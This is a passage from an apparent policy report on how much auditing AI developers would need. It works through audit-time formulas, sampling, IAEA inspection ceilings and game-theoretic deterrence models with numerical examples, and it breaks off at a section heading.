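Accreditation bodies may ask a certification body to show that its average audit time is not significantly above or below what the tables would give. This mainly helps to catch bodies that sell short audits, but an unusually thorough body may also have to justify its longer ones. IAF does accept, though, that bodies working mainly in high-risk industries will have higher averages.

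### One licensee, ten and a hundred

After the initial audit, each yearly surveillance audit takes about a third as long. The recertification audit in the third year takes about two thirds as long as a new initial audit would. If the initial audit takes T days and the company does not change, the first cycle, including recertification, takes about T + T/3 + T/3 + 2T/3 = 7T/3 days. Each later cycle takes about 4T/3 days.

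The table below applies this to a company of 20 people and one of 2,000, both seeking quality certificates in medium-risk industries with no adjustments. It then gives totals for two groups of licensees, each with nine small companies for every large one.

| Licensees | Initial audit | Surveillance, two audits | Recertification | First cycle | Each later cycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One with 20 people | 3 | 1 + 1 | 2 | 7 days | 4 days |
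| One with 2,000 people | 15 | 5 + 5 | 10 | 35 days | 20 days |
| 10 (9 small, 1 large) | 42 | 14 + 14 | 28 | 98 days | 56 days |
| 100 (90 small, 10 large) | 420 | 140 + 140 | 280 | 980 days | 560 days |

The work grows in direct proportion to the number of licensees, but the total for a hundred companies is still modest. An auditor who spends 150 days a year on audits could do 450 days of auditing in three years, so two or three auditors could handle all hundred companies if the work were spread evenly over time.

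The audit work may not be spread evenly over the years. If all hundred companies apply in the same year, the auditors have 420 days of work that year, 140 in each of the next two and 280 in the year after. A law that applies to every developer from a single date would create this kind of peak when few auditors have any experience with the standard. Staggered deadlines would spread the work out.

The formula requires more audit time per employee at small companies. The initial audit takes 0.15 days per employee at the company of 20 and 0.0075 days at the company of 2,000, a twentyfold difference. The fee and the interruption may be a serious burden for a start-up.

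These totals also exclude travel, the separate review before the certification decision and the accreditation of the auditors. They are too low if the auditors find many problems, because ISO/IEC 42006 requires a certification body to schedule extra time for each nonconformity whose correction it needs to evaluate, as NABCB's checklist shows. Careless licensees therefore take more work to audit than the same number of careful ones.

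### When auditors may visit only some of the sites

A company may have hundreds of shops or branch offices, and visiting them all would be very expensive. IAF's MD 1, the companion document on organisations with many sites, lets the certification body visit a sample. The minimum sample is the square root of the number of sites, rounded up, for the initial audit and 0.6 times the square root for each yearly surveillance audit. For recertification, it is the full square root again, or 0.8 times the square root if the management system has proved effective. The auditors also examine the central office that runs the system.

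Auditors would thus visit at least 10 branches of a 100-branch company for the initial audit, 6 in each surveillance year and 8 or 10 at recertification. With 400 branches, the initial sample would be 20, so four times as many branches means only twice as many visits.

The certification body can also shorten the visits, because head office handles some of the requirements for all sites. MD 1 limits this reduction to 50% per sampled site, according to European Accreditation's *Calculation of MDs for sites* (2019), a reply to an auditor's question. The auditor complained that a one-room store might need only an hour or two, much less than the time calculated with the formula. European Accreditation's worked example starts from 1.5 days for a site with up to five people, halves that to 0.75 and assigns 80% of it to the visit, which rounds to half a day on site. European Accreditation added that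 an IAF committee was reconsidering how to calculate audit time.

Suppose each of the 100 branches has 20 staff. Ten sampled visits at 1.5 days each take 15 days, plus the time at the central office. A hundred independent companies of 20 people would need 300 days. The saving depends on a single management system controlling all the branches, so that findings at one branch are evidence about the others. Auditors cannot sample separate AI developers like this, because a sound process at one company is not evidence about its competitor. A government could still inspect only some developers each year, but it would learn little about the rest.

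Sampling is also much more likely to catch common faults than rare ones. If 10 of the 100 branches break a rule and the auditors choose 10 branches at random, they have a 67% chance of visiting at least one that breaks it. If only one branch breaks the rule, the chance is 10%. For a company with 400 branches and a sample of 20, the chance is 88% if a tenth of the branches break the rule and 5% if only one does.

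This is a serious limitation for AI safety, where the main worry may be one dangerous model among many harmless ones. ISO/IEC 17021-1 allows auditors to sample sites only where the sites carry out the same activity. By analogy, an auditor might sample routine updates of a model, but a new model with much greater capabilities should be examined separately.

### Nuclear inspections and their ceilings

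The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, and it bases its inspections on the diversion it wants to detect. In a booklet on its methods, the IAEA (1985) defined a "significant quantity" as roughly the amount of material from which a nuclear explosive might be made, which was 8 kilograms for plutonium. The agency aimed to detect a diversion in about the time a state would need to turn the material into weapon components, which it estimated at 7 to 10 days for plutonium metal and a year for natural uranium.

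The IAEA also chose a detection probability, planning its measurements to have a 90–95% chance of revealing the loss of a significant quantity and less than a 5% chance of a false alarm. It then adapted these goals to what was feasible at each plant. The IAF tables give the usual length of an audit but no estimate of how likely an audit of that length is to find a serious fault.

States limited the agency's access. Paragraph 80 of INFCIRC/153, the model for safeguards agreements under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, sets yearly ceilings on routine inspection of facilities with more than five effective kilograms of nuclear material. An effective kilogram counts plutonium at its full weight and discounts uranium according to its enrichment. In the table, E is the greater of the facility's stock and its yearly throughput, both in effective kilograms.

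| Facility | Ceiling on routine inspection per year |
|---|---|
| Reactor or sealed store | 50 person-days |
| Other facility with plutonium or uranium enriched above 5% | 30 × √E person-days, but never below 450 |
| Any other facility | 100 + 0.4 × E person-days |

The agreement sets the fixed amounts in person-years of 300 person-days each. A person-day is a day on which one inspector has access to the facility for up to eight hours.

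For a plant that holds 100 kilograms of plutonium, the square-root formula gives 30 × 10 = 300 person-days. That is below the minimum of 450, so the ceiling is 450. Above 225 kilograms, the formula gives more than the minimum. A plant with 900 kilograms has a ceiling of 900 person-days, and one with 3,600 kilograms has a ceiling of 1,800. The agency may spend fewer days than the ceiling allows, even fewer than 450, because the minimum applies only to the ceiling.

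The square root therefore favours large plants, much as the IAF tables favour large companies. The plant with 3,600 kilograms holds 450 significant quantities, and its ceiling allows four person-days for each of them. The plant with 900 kilograms gets eight. This is reasonable to the extent that one visit can cover a larger stock with little extra work. But the number of weapons a state could build grows in proportion to the stock.

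### What wider nuclear verification would take

In the 1990s, governments considered a treaty to end the production of plutonium and highly enriched uranium for weapons. It would have extended inspections to the five recognised nuclear powers and to India, Pakistan and Israel. *Routine Inspection Effort Required for Verification of a Nuclear Material Production Cutoff* (Dougherty, Fainberg and colleagues, 1996) estimated the inspection work from a database of about 875 facilities and the IAEA's past experience with each type of facility.

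They compared three options. Applying full safeguards to all peaceful nuclear activities would take about 35,000 person-days of inspection a year. Restricting declarations and inspections to enrichment plants, reprocessing plants (which extract plutonium from spent fuel) and the facilities that handle their output would take 29,000. The third option, in which states would declare all their nuclear processing facilities but inspectors would concentrate on production and on where the new material went, would take 10,000. The IAEA's whole safeguards department spent 8,200 person-days on inspection in 1993.

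In each option, 19 large reprocessing plants would receive between 60% and 75% of the inspection effort. Under the first option, each plant would receive roughly 1,100 to 1,400 person-days, or about four inspectors present all year. The other facilities in the database would average no more than 16 person-days each. Dougherty and colleagues concluded that limiting total effort would require limiting inspection at these plants. They also warned that some of the plants might close before a treaty took effect, and that the database still lacked many small and military facilities.

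An estimate for AI could be just as sensitive to a few licensees. If a scheme covered a hundred developers and placed four resident evaluators at each of the five most advanced, those twenty people would work about 4,000 days a year, assuming 200 days each. The hundred ordinary quality audits in the earlier example would together take an average of about 330 days a year over the first cycle. The size of the inspectorate would then depend mainly on how many developers needed residents, and hardly at all on how many small firms were in the scheme.

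About a third of the effort in the nuclear estimate was for France and Britain, where Euratom, the European nuclear agency, already carried out inspections. Letting Euratom do this work would reduce the IAEA's workload, though someone would still have to pay for it. Remote monitoring could also replace some visits to spent fuel stores. Similarly, AI developers could give a shared evaluator secure remote access to their models, which would save travel but not the time it takes to design the tests and understand the results.

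Undeclared sites are harder to deal with. Dougherty and colleagues added a separate allowance for "challenge" inspections, which would investigate suspicions of secret production. They discussed a quota of two per state per year, and a rule that a state whose challenge reveals no violation should pay the full cost. The allowance rests on much weaker evidence than the routine estimates because nobody had yet defined how such inspections would work. Similarly, a formula based on declared facts cannot account for a model that a developer conceals from its auditor.

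### Costs paid once and costs that recur

The IAEA's safeguards department had a budget of about $71 million in 1993, including outside contributions. That is roughly $8,700 per person-day of inspection, far more than an inspector's daily pay. The budget also covered the department's other work, some of which does not grow with the number of visits.

The same is true of any shared standard. Someone has to write the standard, develop the tests, publish guidance on unclear phrases and prepare training for auditors, whether they will audit ten companies or a hundred. AIQI's *ISO/IEC 42006 Course*, for example, is a free online course for certification bodies, accreditation bodies and their clients, and each additional learner adds almost nothing to its cost. But the costs of interviewing a developer's staff, reading its records and testing its models recur with every licensee.

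If the shared work takes F days and auditing one licensee takes v days on average, then N licensees require F + N × v days, or F/N + v each. Suppose the shared work takes 1,000 days (an invented figure) and each audit averages 9.8 days, as in the first cycle of the quality example. Ten licensees then require 1,098 days, or about 110 each, and a hundred require 1,980 days, or about 20 each. Adding more licensees reduces the average only a little further, because it can never fall below 9.8 days.

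Accreditation costs fit neither category, because they grow with the number of auditors. For example, UKAS does desk reviews of certification bodies after a rule change. Four certification bodies that share a hundred clients need four reviews, however they divide the clients.

Shared costs also recur whenever the standard changes. A test of dangerous capabilities may become useless once developers have trained their models on similar questions, or once every new model passes it, and evaluators must then write another. A revision can also create work at every licensee, because ISO/IEC 17021-1 requires a certification body that changes its requirements to verify that each client meets the new ones. The faster AI develops, the less a scheme can treat F as a one-time cost.

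Legal design also affects the amount of inspection. Where each developer writes its own safety framework, as in Illinois, much of the interpretation that a shared standard would require only once is repeated for each developer and becomes part of v. If California's independent verification organisations do not share the tests they propose, each must do the fixed work, F, itself. Competition might still produce better tests, but building several sets is harder to justify when there are fewer developers.

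### Audit time for AI management systems

For AI management systems, certification bodies must calculate audit time using the method in Annex A of ISO/IEC 42006. The audit team may divide the time among its members but may not reduce the total. The headings in a late draft from ISO/IEC (2025) show the method's basic structure, which closely resembles IAF's. The certification body counts the people under the organisation's control who take part in "AI life cycle processes", and then adjusts the result. A bank with 10,000 employees and a 40-person AI department would start from about 40.

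*Calculating Headcount for ISO/IEC 42001 Audits*, a guide from the audit firm Sensiba, attributes the following figures to ISO/IEC 42006. The final edition's figures may differ. An AI producer is responsible for designing, developing, testing and deploying AI products, while a user only uses them. The last column gives IAF's figures for a quality audit with the same number of effective personnel.

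| People | AI user (days) | AI producer (days) | Several roles (days) | Quality audit (days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 3.5 | 5 | 6.5 | 1.5–2 |
| 16–25 | 4.5 | 7 | 9.5 | 3 |
| 86–125 | 8 | 12 | 16 | 7 |
| 126–175 | 9 | 13 | 17.5 | 8 |

Sensiba advises companies to count risk managers, compliance staff, and the IT and security teams that support the AI work, as well as engineers. Contractors and part-time staff count according to their hours. Counting contractors makes it harder to shorten an audit by outsourcing, although the company still has to decide whose work is relevant and the certification body has to check that decision.

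Ireland's standards body, NSAI, says it raises or lowers the base time for each client by a percentage. The percentage depends on scores for features such as regulated sectors, the complexity of the AI systems, sensitive or high-risk uses and reliance on third parties. NSAI explains the calculation to the client before the work begins.

Whether technical experts' time counts towards the required audit duration affects how much expertise an audit contains. ISO/IEC 17021-1 excludes their time, so an expert's hours are added to those of the auditors. The added clause in ISO/IEC 42006 says that the times in Annex A relate to the audit team "and potential technical experts on site". If this means that the experts' hours count towards the total, a certification body could bring in a machine-learning specialist without lengthening the audit, but the auditors would have less time for everything else.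 IAF considers a day with a lead auditor and an expert more effective than a day with the auditor alone.

### A small staff with a large model

An auditor can check headcount against payroll records and does not need to judge how dangerous a model is. Headcount also suits what a management-system audit examines, because more people usually means more teams, more handovers between them and more records to read. It is probably a sensible starting point for most companies that seek an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, such as a software firm with a few AI products.

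It fits a frontier developer much less well. A laboratory with 150 people might train models on enormous computing resources and release six a year. If it had several roles, its initial audit would take 17.5 days by Sensiba's figures. If surveillance takes a third of that, as under IAF's rules, the auditors would have about six days a year, or one for each release. An insurer where 150 people use AI products bought from others would get nine days for its initial audit. The laboratory's work could affect millions more people, but its initial audit would be less than twice as long.

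The percentage adjustments would narrow this gap but not close it. If NSAI's scores for complexity and high-risk use added 50%, the laboratory's initial audit would take about 26 days, and each release would get a day and a half of surveillance. NSAI's list of features names neither computing power nor the number of releases, although a certification body could consider computing power under complexity.

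Automation makes headcount an even weaker guide to how much auditing a developer needs. IAF treats a high level of automation as a reason to shorten an audit, presumably because a machine that repeats the same operation thousands of times needs less checking than a large workforce. But a developer that uses AI agents to write code or test models is automating work that involves judgement. Its headcount would fall while the number of decisions to audit stayed the same or grew. The formula could then shorten its audit twice, first for having fewer staff and again for being highly automated.

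Training computation is an obvious alternative, since European, Illinois and New York law already use it to decide which developers to cover. Like the IAEA's effective kilograms, it measures the source of concern rather than the people around it. But the resemblance is weak, because a given amount of plutonium can always yield roughly the same number of bombs, while developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same computation. A formula based on computation would need frequent revision, and it would miss a model with unusual abilities that took little computation to train.

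Counting releases would tie the auditor's time more closely to the developer's activity. A scheme could set a base number of days from headcount and add a fixed number for each new model, much as INFCIRC/153 gives the less sensitive facilities 100 person-days plus an amount that depends on their material. At five days for each of its six releases, the laboratory would get about 36 days a year after its first audit instead of six. Developers would then have a reason to describe a new model as an update of an old one, so the standard would need to define "new model" in a way that an auditor could apply.

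The environmental rules in MD 5 offer another option. They class nuclear sites and financial institutions, among others, as special cases outside the table, and the certification body must work out and justify the audit time for each one individually. An auditor could do the same for every frontier developer, since there are only a handful. But the developer and its auditor could then bargain over audit time again, unless an accreditation body or a regulator had to approve the result.

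## What formal models say about inspection and penalties

Formulas for audit time set how long an audit lasts, but they do not predict whether the developer will obey the standard. Since the 1960s, economists and game theorists have studied that question with simple models in which someone subject to a rule weighs the gain from breaking it against the possible loss. They built most of these models for crime, pollution and arms control. The arithmetic is easy to apply to AI developers, but some of the assumptions fit them badly.

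### When compliance pays

Much of this work starts from an essay that the economist Gary Becker first published in 1968. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, treats a potential offender as an ordinary decision-maker, who commits an offence if it promises more than he could get by using his time and resources in other ways. A licensee that cares only about its average profit will therefore comply if

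q × s × P ≥ G,

where q is the inspection probability, s the detection probability, P the penalty and G the gain from violating, such as the money saved by skipping safety tests. If the two sides are equal the licensee is indifferent, and the examples below assume that it then complies.

The inspection probability q depends on the number of licensees. An inspectorate with B audit-days a year can carry out B/d audits if each takes d days. If it spreads them evenly over N licensees, q = B/(N × d), up to a maximum of 1.

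Suppose the inspectorate has 600 audit-days a year and each audit takes 60, so it can carry out ten audits a year. An audit detects half of all violations, the penalty is $30 million, and a licensee gains $10 million by violating. A licensee that violates and is certain to be audited faces an expected penalty of $15 million, so it complies as long as its chance of being audited is at least two thirds. Ten audits are enough to maintain that chance for up to 15 licensees. With 20 licensees, the chance falls to one half and the expected penalty to $7.5 million, so every licensee does better by violating.

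The last three columns of the table give the level each quantity must reach to secure compliance if the other two stay the same.

| Licensees | Inspection probability | Expected penalty | Audit-days needed | Detection probability needed | Penalty needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | $15 million | 400 | 0.33 | $20 million |
| 15 | 0.67 | $10 million | 600 | 0.5 | $30 million |
| 20 | 0.5 | $7.5 million | 800 | 0.67 | $40 million |
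| 40 | 0.25 | $3.75 million | 1,600 | Impossible | $80 million |
| 100 | 0.1 | $1.5 million | 4,000 | Impossible | $200 million |

With 20 licensees, the probability of detection, the budget or the penalty would have to rise by one third. The probability of detection cannot exceed 1, so even perfect audits would keep no more than 30 licensees compliant. The budget has no such limit, but it must grow in proportion to the number of licensees. In theory, a legislature can raise the penalty at almost no cost.

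The inspectorate could also shorten its audits to 30 days each. It could then audit all 20 licensees every year, and they would comply if the shorter audits still caught at least a third of violations. So the inspectorate needs to know how the length of an audit affects the share of violations it catches.

Where licensees pay for their own yearly audits, as under ISO/IEC 42001 and the Illinois Act, the audit budget grows with N and the inspection probability stays close to 1. Compliance then depends on how likely an audit is to detect a violation and how large the penalty is. Illinois caps the penalty for a first violation at $1 million, so an audit that catches half of all violations would deter only those worth less than $500,000 to the licensee. The actual threshold is lower because the Attorney General must also win in court.

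A licensee that is indifferent to risk responds only to the expected penalty, which is the probability of being penalised multiplied by the size of the penalty. The inspectorate with 20 licensees could therefore audit one of them a year, chosen at random, and set the penalty for a violation at $400 million. The expected penalty would be $10 million, and the inspectorate would use 60 audit-days instead of 800. Becker showed that this reasoning, taken to its limit, favours a probability near zero and an enormous penalty. But he also showed that offenders who like risk respond more to a change in the probability, while those who dislike it respond more to a change in the penalty. Estimates for seven American felonies suggested that offenders liked risk. A large company may be more cautious than those offenders, but a start-up that will fail without a quick success has little reason to be.

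The probability of detection depends on how many controls an auditor examines and how often the auditor notices a deficiency in them. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) considers an auditor who examines 8 of an organisation's 20 controls and notices a deficiency in an examined control 80% of the time. The chance of catching any given deficiency is 0.8 × 8/20, or 32%, and rises to 69% over three yearly audits. The text concludes that better detection and better-chosen samples are worth more than extra auditors, because automated checks cost almost nothing to repeat. That may be true of costs, but perfect detection on 8 controls would raise the yearly chance only to 40%, while examining all 20 at the original detection rate would raise it to 80%. The three-year figure also assumes that the audits are independent. If the auditor's method cannot reveal a certain fault, every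 audit will miss it.

### When the authority can punish only a few

An authority may see far more violations than it can punish. Kleiman and Kilmer (2009) studied how offenders behave when punishment is scarce in *The dynamics of deterrence*. Suppose the authority oversees 20 licensees and sees every violation, but can impose only five sanctions a year. The penalty is still $30 million and the gain $10 million.

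Full compliance and full violation can each sustain themselves under the same law, with the same authority and companies. If all 20 licensees comply, one that violated would be the only offender and would be certain to lose $30 million for a gain of $10 million, so each continues to comply. If all 20 violate, each has a one in four chance of punishment and an expected penalty of $7.5 million. A licensee that began to comply on its own would give up $10 million to avoid that expected penalty, so each continues to violate.

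The tipping point is 15 violators. With five sanctions spread among them, each violator faces an expected penalty of exactly $10 million. A sixteenth licensee would expect to pay $9.4 million, so it would profit by violating too.

The earlier example with ten audits has no such tipping point. If all 20 licensees violate, the auditors catch about five a year, and the expected penalty is again $7.5 million. But auditors spend as much time on licensees that comply as on those that violate, so one company's compliance does not raise the risk for the others. Sanctions, by contrast, go only to violators, so when most licensees comply, all five sanctions remain available for the next offender.

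An authority stuck with 20 violators could raise its capacity from five sanctions to seven. The expected penalty would then be $10.5 million even if all 20 kept violating, so compliance would be the better choice for all of them. With nobody left to punish, the authority could return to a capacity of five. For this reason, Kleiman and Kilmer argue that a greater capacity to punish can reduce the amount of punishment.

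If the authority cannot get two more sanctions, it can concentrate the five it has, for example by announcing that it will pursue only ten named licensees for now. Each of them faces at least a one-in-two chance of punishment, so they comply, and the authority can then extend the threat to the other ten. Kleiman (2005), in *When Brute Force Fails*, recommends concentrating enforcement against crime in stages like this. He warns that offenders may not notice even a large change in their risk unless someone tells them.

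In theory, an authority that can punish only one violator can still get everyone to comply. In *Positive feedback and strategic enforcement* (2009), a post on the blog The Volokh Conspiracy, Kleiman imagines two people, Al and Bob, for whom compliance costs $10 and the penalty is $15. If the authority can punish only one of them and picks at random, both violate, because the expected penalty of $7.50 is less than the cost of complying. If it announces that it will punish Al first if both violate, Al complies because he is sure to be punished otherwise. That leaves Bob as the only possible violator, so he complies too. The same reasoning extends to a hundred people.

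An authority for AI could rank developers by the capability of their models, with the most dangerous first. This ranking is fragile, though, because each developer has to trust that everyone above it will comply. If the top developer violates the standard by accident, the authority uses its one sanction on that developer, and the rest can violate without being punished.

In Illinois, the capacity to sanction developers depends on how many lawyers the Attorney General's office can spare. A handful of large developers is unlikely to overwhelm the office through numbers alone. But one case against a company with a large legal budget could occupy the office for years, and the other developers would know this.

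### Watching past violators more closely

Legal limits on fines can leave penalties too small to deter violations. *Regulatory dealing* describes a puzzle about the US Environmental Protection Agency. The agency rarely pursued the violations it saw, and the penalties firms could expect were small compared with the cost of compliance, yet firms complied much of the time. In 1988 the economist Winston Harrington proposed an explanation in which the regulator divides firms into two groups according to their record, with different inspection probabilities and fines. A firm caught violating moves to the stricter group and can return by complying.

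Suppose the law caps the penalty at $8 million, less than the $10 million gain from violating. Even if yearly audits caught every violation, a licensee that violated would still come out $2 million ahead. Now suppose the regulator audits licensees in good standing one year in five and moves any violator it finds to a watch list. It audits licensees on the list every year, and each clean audit gives them a one in five chance of returning to good standing. Audits catch every violation in both groups.

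A licensee in good standing expects to make $8.4 million a year by violating, because it pays the penalty only one year in five. A watched licensee can make $2 million by violating, but it wants to return to good standing. If it values next year's dollar at 90 cents, complying for as long as it is watched is worth about $32.9 million to it over time. Violating for one more year and then complying is worth $31.6 million, so it complies now.

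Each licensee spends an average of five years in good standing and five on the watch list. Of 20 licensees, about ten comply at any given time, and the regulator carries out about 12 audits a year. Without the watch list, no licensee would comply even if the regulator carried out 20 audits a year.

The other ten licensees are still violating, and the model depends on this, because the freedom to violate is the reward for a good record. A regulator might accept that for a pollutant that does gradual damage, but it is a poor arrangement for AI models that could help someone make a biological weapon. The watch list would be more useful for these models if being listed were itself a burden, for instance if listed developers had to house resident auditors or get approval for each release. Developers in good standing might then comply to stay off it.

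Raymond (1999), in *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted*, points out that Harrington's result assumes identical firms with known compliance costs, and finds that it may not hold when the regulator is unsure of those costs. Cason and Gangadharan (2006), in *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement*, had laboratory participants move between two such groups. Compliance changed less sharply than Harrington's model predicts, which they explained by people's limited ability to work out the best strategy.

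*Regulatory dealing* offers a rival explanation for the puzzle, in which the agency overlooks some violations to get better compliance elsewhere. Few fines and widespread compliance therefore do not prove that a watch list is working.

### Why inspectors keep their dates secret

The models described so far treat the inspection probability as given. In an inspection game, the inspector and the licensee each choose a strategy with the other's in mind. *Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 1995) traces the field to the arms control problems of the 1960s. In one of the earliest games, introduced by Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation in 1962, the inspector has fewer visits than there are periods, and the licensee, who can count the visits, chooses when to break the rules.

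The smallest version has two periods, one visit and at most one violation. The table gives the licensee's payoff, which is also the inspector's loss. The licensee gains 1 from a successful violation and loses 1 if caught.

| | Licensee complies in period 1 | Licensee violates in period 1 |
|---|---|---|
| **Inspector visits in period 1** | 1 (it violates safely in period 2) | −1 (the inspector catches it) |
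| **Inspector waits** | 0 (the visit will come in period 2) | 1 (it gets away with the violation) |

Each side does worse if it is predictable. If the inspector always visits in period 1, the licensee violates in period 2, and if the inspector always waits, the licensee violates immediately. Suppose the inspector visits in period 1 with probability p. The licensee's expected payoff is then p if it complies in that period and −p + (1 − p) = 1 − 2p if it violates. These are equal when p = 1/3. The licensee would violate immediately if p were lower and wait if it were higher.

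Similarly, let the licensee violate in period 1 with probability y. The inspector expects to lose 1 − 2y by visiting and y by waiting. These losses are equal in equilibrium, so y is also 1/3. The licensee's expected payoff is 1/3, compared with 1 if it knew the date of the visit. Keeping the date secret therefore reduces the licensee's gain by two thirds without any extra visits.

von Stengel (2014), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, solves the game for any number of periods, visits and violations. His formulas also show the limits of secrecy. With one visit in twelve months and the same payoffs, the licensee can still expect 11/13, or about 85% of the value of a successful violation.

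The inspector can do better by committing to inspection probabilities in advance. In 1966 Michael Maschler analysed an inspector who announces the probability of a visit in each period and then uses a random device to decide whether to visit. Both sides in his version prefer compliance to a violation that the inspector catches, since a violation means that the inspection scheme has failed. The inspector uses the same probability as before, but the licensee now complies as long as a visit is still possible. The licensee is indifferent between complying and violating at that probability, but the inspector could always make it prefer compliance by announcing a slightly higher one.

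In the two-period game, the licensee will still violate in period 2 if the random draw placed the only visit in period 1. Von Stengel mentions a possible extension in which a treaty sets the overall frequency of inspections instead of a fixed number, and a public random device decides when they happen. The licensee then couldn't infer from a visit in March whether there would be one in April.

If the inspectorate cannot commit to an audit rate in advance, a higher penalty can reduce auditing without reducing violations. Suppose an audit costs the inspectorate $300,000 and always detects a violation, and each detection is worth $3 million to the inspectorate. Auditing a licensee is then worthwhile only if the chance of a violation is at least 10%. Suppose also that the licensee gains $10 million from a violation and pays a $30 million penalty if caught. In equilibrium, the licensee violates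 10% of the time and the inspectorate audits it with probability 1/3, so the expected penalty equals the gain. If the penalty doubles, the audit probability falls to 1/6, which halves the inspectorate's expected audit costs, but the licensee still violates 10% of the time.

*AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) applies a game of this kind to AI systems that check one another, and calls this result the "paradox of penalties". In the laboratory experiments it cites, higher penalties reduced inspection, as predicted, but offenders responded to them more than the theory predicts.

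An announced inspection rate works only if licensees believe it. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026) notes that when audits are hidden, people respond to the probability of an audit that they imagine, which may be lower than the real one. An inspectorate should therefore publish how often it inspects and keep secret whom it will visit and when.

In the example with ten audits and 15 licensees, publishing the list in advance would leave five licensees free to violate. If the inspectorate instead draws the ten names at random after the licensees have decided whether to comply, each faces a two in three chance of an audit, and all 15 comply.

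But random audits can fail to deter anyone if they are spread over too many licensees. With ten audits and 20 licensees, each licensee has a one-half chance of being audited, and none of them complies. The inspectorate would do better to announce that it will draw its ten audits from 15 named licensees. Those 15 would comply and the other five would not, which might be tolerable if the five were the least dangerous developers.

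Yearly audits on agreed dates can surprise a developer only through the choice of records to inspect, so an auditor who picks the same sample each time loses most of the benefit of surprise.

### A handful of very large developers

With five large developers, 600 audit-days a year would allow 120 days at each. The inspectorate can visit every developer, so the number of licensees hardly matters any more. The difficulties are in the other terms of the deterrence condition. The theory is also less developed for small groups. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026) leaves open how to extend its results to a finite number of agents, partial or noisy verification, and richer kinds of penalty.

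The models usually assume that the regulator knows what a violation is worth to the developer. *Governing AI Forgetting* (2026) models audits that check whether a developer has removed people's data from a trained AI system. It assumes that the auditor knows the amount of data involved and a key technical property of the system, and suggests that public registries and investigative powers could supply these facts. But no registry records the value of a three-month lead over a competitor, and the developer itself may not know it.

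A single penalty works badly when developers' gains from violating differ widely. Suppose that of the 20 licensees in the first example, 18 would gain $5 million by violating and two frontier developers would gain $100 million. The expected penalty of $7.5 million would deter the 18 but not the other two. The 90% compliance rate would make the policy look successful even though the developers with the most to gain were undeterred. Garvie and Keeler find, in a model of pollution control, that a regulator with limited powers will usually direct more effort at firms with higher compliance costs. Here, that would mean auditing the two frontier developers every year, which would raise their expected penalty to only $15 million. More inspection could not raise it further. To deter them, the penalty itself would have to reach $200 million.

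With so few competitors, the gain from violating also depends on what the others do. If one laboratory skips its safety tests and releases a model early, its rivals lose more customers by finishing their own tests. They might all comply or all violate, much as in Kleiman and Kilmer's model, even if the authority had plenty of sanctions.

A penalty also has to be collectable. A start-up with $5 million in assets can lose only $5 million, even if the statutory fine is higher. Large developers can pay far more, but the law caps their fines. In Europe, the maximum for a company with a turnover of $20 billion is $600 million. If a yearly check caught half of all violations, that fine would deter only violations that gained the company up to $300 million. An early release could plausibly be worth more than that to a frontier developer.

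Losing permission to operate would cost such a company much more than a fine. But a government may hesitate to revoke permission from one of only five suppliers, especially if its own agencies use the company's models. If the company expects the government to hesitate, the threat does not deter it.

### Harms that no fine could match

The deterrence condition compares the penalty with the developer's gain, not with the harm to everyone else. A fine of $200 million can therefore deter a violation that might do $100 billion of damage, as long as the violation is deliberate and the developer stands to gain less than the expected fine. Becker accounted for harm when he asked how many offences a society should permit, given the cost of preventing them. The answer is more than zero for burglary, but as close to zero as inspection can bring it for a violation that could kill thousands of people.

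Violations are more common than that in the models. In the inspection game without commitment, the licensee violates 10% of the time, and under Harrington's scheme half of the licensees may be violating. Developers can also break a rule by mistake, which a penalty can prevent only by making them more careful.

Small probabilities add up over the years. Suppose each of five developers has a 2% chance every year of releasing a model with a catastrophic flaw. The chance of at least one such release in ten years is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or 64%. If auditors examined every model before release and caught 80% of the flaws, each developer's yearly chance would fall to 0.4% and the ten-year chance to 18%. An audit that found the same flaws six months after release might lead to the same fines, but it could come too late to prevent the damage.

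*Timely inspection and deterrence* builds this into an inspection game through a "critical time", the time within which the inspector must detect a violation for the agreement to achieve its purpose. The IAEA's deadlines for detecting plutonium diversion follow the same reasoning. For a dangerous AI model, the critical time may be very short, because anyone can copy the weights once they are published. Yearly audits cannot meet such a deadline, but a rule barring release until an auditor has examined the model could. The rule would also work against a developer that no fine would deter.

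### Auditors who stay silent or make mistakes

The examples so far assume that the auditor reports every violation it finds, but an auditor that depends on the licensee for its next contract may not. If it reports only half of them, a licensee in the first example that is audited every year would expect to lose 0.5 × 0.5 × $30 million, or $7.5 million, by violating, and so would violate. A bigger budget would not help, because the inspection probability is already 1. To deter the licensee, the auditor would have to report at least two thirds of the violations it finds to the authority.

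Deterring an auditor from suppressing a finding also requires that the chance of exposure, multiplied by what the auditor would then lose, exceed the value of keeping the client. Accreditation bodies and regulators can raise the chance of exposure by repeating some audits themselves, and can raise the loss by withdrawing recognition from auditors that hid findings. Because there are only a few frontier developers, each contract is worth a great deal to the auditor, so the deterrent has to be stronger.

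In the game behind the paradox of penalties, the violation rate also depends on the auditor's costs and rewards, not on the size of the licensee's penalty. Rewarding auditors for each violation they find would reduce violations in the model, but it would also tempt them to invent some. Illinois and California have ruled out payment by result, so a thorough auditor's reward would have to come from its reputation or from whoever assigns the next contract.

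Honest auditors also make mistakes, and penalising a compliant licensee weakens deterrence because compliance no longer fully protects a company. The deterrence condition becomes q × (s − e) × P ≥ G, where e is the chance that an audit wrongly finds a violation. If e is 0.1 in the first example, the ten audits can deter only 12 licensees instead of 15. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* likewise finds that false positives reduce the benefit of audits and can lead to excessive penalties. *Inspector Leadership* (2009) observes that both the inspector and the licensee want to avoid false alarms, which is one reason to doubt models that treat them as pure opponents.

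Such errors are likely when a requirement is vague. If a standard calls for "adequate" testing and two auditors interpret "adequate" differently, the same testing can pass with one auditor and fail with the other.

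## How vague requirements are interpreted and how far inspectors agree

Standards for AI contain many vague words like "adequate", often because the drafters could not agree on anything more exact or did not yet know what to ask for. Either the drafters decide what such a word requires of a particular developer when they write the standard, or an auditor, a regulator or a court has to decide later.

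### Precise rules and open standards

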